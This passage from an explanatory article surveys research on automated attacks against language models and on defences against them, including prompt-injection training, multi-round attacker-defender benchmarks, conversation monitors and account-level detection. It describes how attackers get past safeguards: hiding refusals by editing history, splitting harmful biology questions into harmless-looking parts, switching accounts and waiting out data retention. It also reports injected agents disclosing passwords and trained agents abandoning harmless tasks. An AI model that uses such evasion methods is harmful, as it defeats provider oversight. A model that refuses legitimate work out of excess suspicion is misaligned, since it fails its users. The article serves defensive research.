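novelty reward = success × (1 − share explained),

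where success is 1 or 0. A working attack that known strategies explain at 0.9 earns 0.1, one that they explain at 0.2 earns 0.8, and a failed attack earns nothing. The system updates its list of strategies every 25 training steps, so a new trick soon stops earning the extra reward.

By this measure, RL-Hammer's collection stopped adding new strategies early. Its strategies explained about 0.20 of a set of unfamiliar attacks on Qwen, compared with about 0.60 for PIPETTE-Red's. Training on PIPETTE-Red's collection also produced the strongest agent in all four settings. However, that collection was the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections on Qwen, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of size. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and they have not checked the model that judges novelty against human labels.

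A low attack success rate can also hide a loss of usefulness. Llama completed 40.2% of harmless tasks before training, but 15.5% after supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's collection. An agent that stops whenever a document looks suspicious will resist most injections but also abandon the user's work. The full PIPETTE method trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request, and rewards individual words that continue the task safely. After this training, Llama completed 41.2% of harmless tasks, and 250 attempts per task with TAP produced no successful attacks.

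### Why memory also helps the defender

Besides training the model, a defender can change the input it receives. Novikova and colleagues note that R³ can hide refusals from the target only because the user's software supplies the conversation history.

Jain and colleagues measured how much a defender gains from memory. Their benchmark, Adaptive Adversaries, has 21 scenarios in which a defender model does a job while reading text that an attacker partly controls. In one, the defender is a coding assistant whose context contains a previous user's password. In another, the defender decides whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker writes the rebuttal to the reviewers. A program checks whether the defender disclosed the password, accepted the paper or otherwise broke the scenario's rule.

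The attacker has up to 15 rounds and keeps its earlier messages, the defender's replies and the checker's feedback, while the defender normally starts each round with no history. In the main experiment, each of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) played both roles, for 945 contests in all. Only three attacks succeeded in the first round, but 108 succeeded within 15. Success rates within 15 rounds were 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini.

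A developer who looked only at the overall rates would miss that Opus and Gemini have opposite weaknesses. In a larger test in July 2026, Opus attacked all three models, including itself. As defenders, Opus disclosed the password in 38 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 14 and Gemini in 12. Gemini accepted the paper in 47 of 60, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none.

Two controls varied each side's memory. In the first, the attacker had 15 attempts whether or not it had its history, and all 13 successes came when it did. With its history, Opus succeeded in 11 of 18 contests as attacker, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in two of 18.

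The other control gave the defender a memory of earlier rounds. Opus attacked all three models in three scenarios, using instructions written for a defender either with or without this memory.

| Attacker's instructions assume | Defender forgets | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| A defender that forgets | 31 of 54 (57.4%) | 17 of 54 (31.5%) |
| A defender that remembers | 2 of 54 (3.7%) | 8 of 54 (14.8%) |

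Giving the defender memory cut the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5% when the attacker's instructions stayed the same. Those instructions were wrong about the defender with memory, but the attacker did even worse against it with correct instructions. If the attacker uses whichever instructions work better against each defender, it still succeeds 31 times against the defender without memory and 17 times against the one with memory.

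Memory helped mostly in the scenario where the attacker hides instructions in a meeting transcript. Successful attacks there fell from 13 of 18 to one, accounting for 12 of the 14 successes that memory prevented. Successes fell only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at five in the paper scenario. Memory of earlier attempts may help a defender recognize a repeated instruction, but it does little when a model discloses a password while explaining how to format one.

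Jain and colleagues added a short paragraph warning the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70. The warning stopped all 13 successful attacks in the paper scenario but none of the 18 in the password scenario.

Developers can also find more weaknesses by using several attackers. Three attackers together found 25 different successful inputs against Opus, 30 against GPT-5.4 and 53 against Gemini, with no input found by more than one attacker. These totals were 1.7 to 2.2 times what the best single attacker found, but took three times as many contests. If the best attacker had kept up its success rate over three times as many contests, it would have found about 45, 48 and 72. The totals are therefore no evidence that pooling attackers is more efficient, though it may reveal different kinds of weakness.

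### Keeping a record of refusals

A provider could prevent backtracking by storing each conversation on its own servers and accepting only the user's next message, so that a refused exchange would remain in the target's context. This could also prevent attacks that rewrite the target's earlier replies, as GRAF does when it removes warnings.

The best evidence comes from R³'s ablation, in which letting the target see every failed turn cut attack success by 15.5 points. A server-side record would create a similar situation, although the ablation did not involve any provider's actual system. The protection ends when the attacker opens a new conversation, as it does in the standard version of Adaptive Adversaries.

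Such a record could also cause false refusals. People often edit a question because the model misunderstood it, and a mistaken refusal that stays in the conversation might make the next refusal more likely. A provider could reduce this risk by letting the user delete the exchange from the model's context while a separate monitor still counts it. This would reduce the user's privacy, because the provider would keep text the user wanted to remove. Storing only the number and category of refusals would reveal less, but would also give the monitor less evidence of what the user was trying to do.

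### Monitoring the whole conversation

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss an attack that develops over several turns. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a monitor that scores the conversation after every turn, giving lower scores to more suspicious conversations. If the score falls to a threshold, the monitor ends the conversation before the user sees the latest reply.

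The developer sets the threshold with a collection of n attack conversations, each labeled with the turn at which it became unsafe. To stop a share γ of future attacks in time, the threshold must stop at least this share of the collection in time:

γ × (n + 1) / n.

With 99 attacks and a target of 90%, the required share is 0.9 × 100/99, or 90 of the 99. The developer chooses the least strict threshold that achieves this. The method then guarantees at least a 90% chance of stopping a new attack, averaged over the random choice of conversations.

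The guarantee holds for any model or scoring method, but only if the new attack comes from the same source as the collection. An attacker can adapt freely within a conversation if the attackers in the collection did so too. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker has practiced against the monitor or uses a new method. A developer who calibrated the monitor on Crescendo, for example, would have no guarantee against X-Teaming.

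The guarantee also does not limit false refusals, since a monitor that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it. How often the monitor wrongly refuses ordinary users depends on how well its score separates attacks from harmless conversations. Zhang and colleagues combine existing jailbreak classifiers with a measure of how unusual a turn is compared with harmless ones, and report fewer false refusals than with the classifiers alone.

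The monitor has to process the whole conversation, but it doesn't need to keep the text afterward, so it can intrude less on privacy than a permanent record would. It also needs an accurate history, because if the client supplies the conversation and has deleted the refusals, the monitor will score the edited version.

### Detecting repeated probing by one account

An attacker can avoid both defenses by spreading the work over many separate conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that, like the one from Srivastav and Zhang's team, split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. A weaker model without safety training writes the questions and combines the answers.

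The approach was tested on 50 difficult multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse. With 12 calls per question, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, 13.3% under PAIR and 13.0% under Crescendo. Splitting the questions into smaller ones raised this to 45.3%, and training the model that splits them raised it to 50.6%. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the smaller questions. They were also harder than ordinary jailbreaks for a classifier to detect one at a time.

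Brown and colleagues therefore propose *stateful* defenses, which keep a record of each user's questions and the model's answers across conversations. If the record points to misuse, the provider blocks that user. They call this approach promising, but it depends on each user keeping the same account, and an attacker can switch accounts.

A similar record could reveal an automated search, because methods such as PAIR send many variations of the same request. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) examines defenses that group related queries and finds that attackers can exploit the grouping method.

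Even an accurate detector can flag many innocent users, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users, so about 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. Security researchers and teachers would be especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because they often ask many related questions about dangerous subjects. A provider could respond to a flag with a human review or a temporary limit instead of an immediate ban.

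Of these defenses, account-level detection also intrudes on privacy the most. It links conversations that a user may have meant to keep separate, and it works better the longer the provider keeps them. Short retention periods limit the intrusion, but a patient attacker can wait until earlier conversations are deleted before trying again.

### Automated attacks in practice

He et al. describe automated attacks followed by training as common practice in industry, citing documents from Google on Gemini, OpenAI on ChatGPT Atlas, Meta on Llama 3 and Microsoft on MAI-Thinking-1. OpenAI's GPT-Red, which also supplies attacks for training defenders, is a single trained model. The practice is therefore evidence that laboratories value automated attackers, but not that they prefer teams of agents.

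The number of attempts an attack needs is one reason to use different attackers for training and testing. He et al. consider methods such as TAP impractical for producing thousands of training examples, because they can require hundreds of attempts per task. They collected examples with a trained attacker instead and used the longer searches only for the final test. X-Teaming could produce a large dataset partly because one of the first few plans usually worked against its three target models.

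Developers can also save successful attacks and replay them. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences three times against each of their three models. The attacks worked in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally defeated, but in only 11.8% on the other two. Saved attacks are therefore useful for checking whether an update has fixed a known weakness, but they are a poor substitute for new attacks when testing the safety of a different model.

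Open tools let outside groups run these tests too. Rahman and colleagues released X-Teaming's code, dataset and trained models, and acknowledge API credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Jain and colleagues released their scenarios and code, which let testers change the models, the number of rounds and what each side keeps in memory. They also ran a competition in March and April 2026, in which teams built attackers and defenders around the same open model, gpt-oss-20b. One team's defender held attackers to a success rate of 8.5%, compared with 29.6% for the organizers' basic version. The team also passed 97.8% of a separate set of harmless tests on the first attempt, suggesting that a defender can be made more secure without refusing more ordinary requests.

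### Whether to publish attack frameworks

Rahman and colleagues argue that publication helps defenders more than attackers, because few datasets cover attacks that unfold over a conversation and smaller groups cannot easily build their own. They also expect motivated attackers to discover the same weaknesses independently. Users must agree to terms that limit the release to research and defense, but this is a weak barrier because the paper includes the instructions for X-Teaming's planner, attacker and optimizer.

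The study of clustering-based defenses justifies publishing its results with the same argument about independent discovery, but it withholds the exact attack strings. The experiments tested only a version of the defense built for the study, so publication does not expose a particular company's system. Defenders can still learn that grouping queries has weaknesses before they rely on it.

Automated attackers weaken the argument that publishing attack methods makes little difference. AutoRedTeamer builds its attacks from research papers, and the coding agents in *Claudini* did much worse without a library of published methods. Even an attacker who could find a method independently may save a lot of time by having software copy it from a paper.

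Jain and colleagues' replay results suggest treating exact attack messages differently from general methods. The messages are most dangerous to the model they were written for, so researchers have good reason to withhold them until its developer has fixed the weakness. A method can produce new messages for other models, so its risk lasts longer, but other researchers need it to reproduce the results and test their own defenses. Researchers could publish the design and measured results but give the code and attack records only to vetted testers. This would preserve much of that benefit but exclude some of the smaller groups that open release is meant to help.
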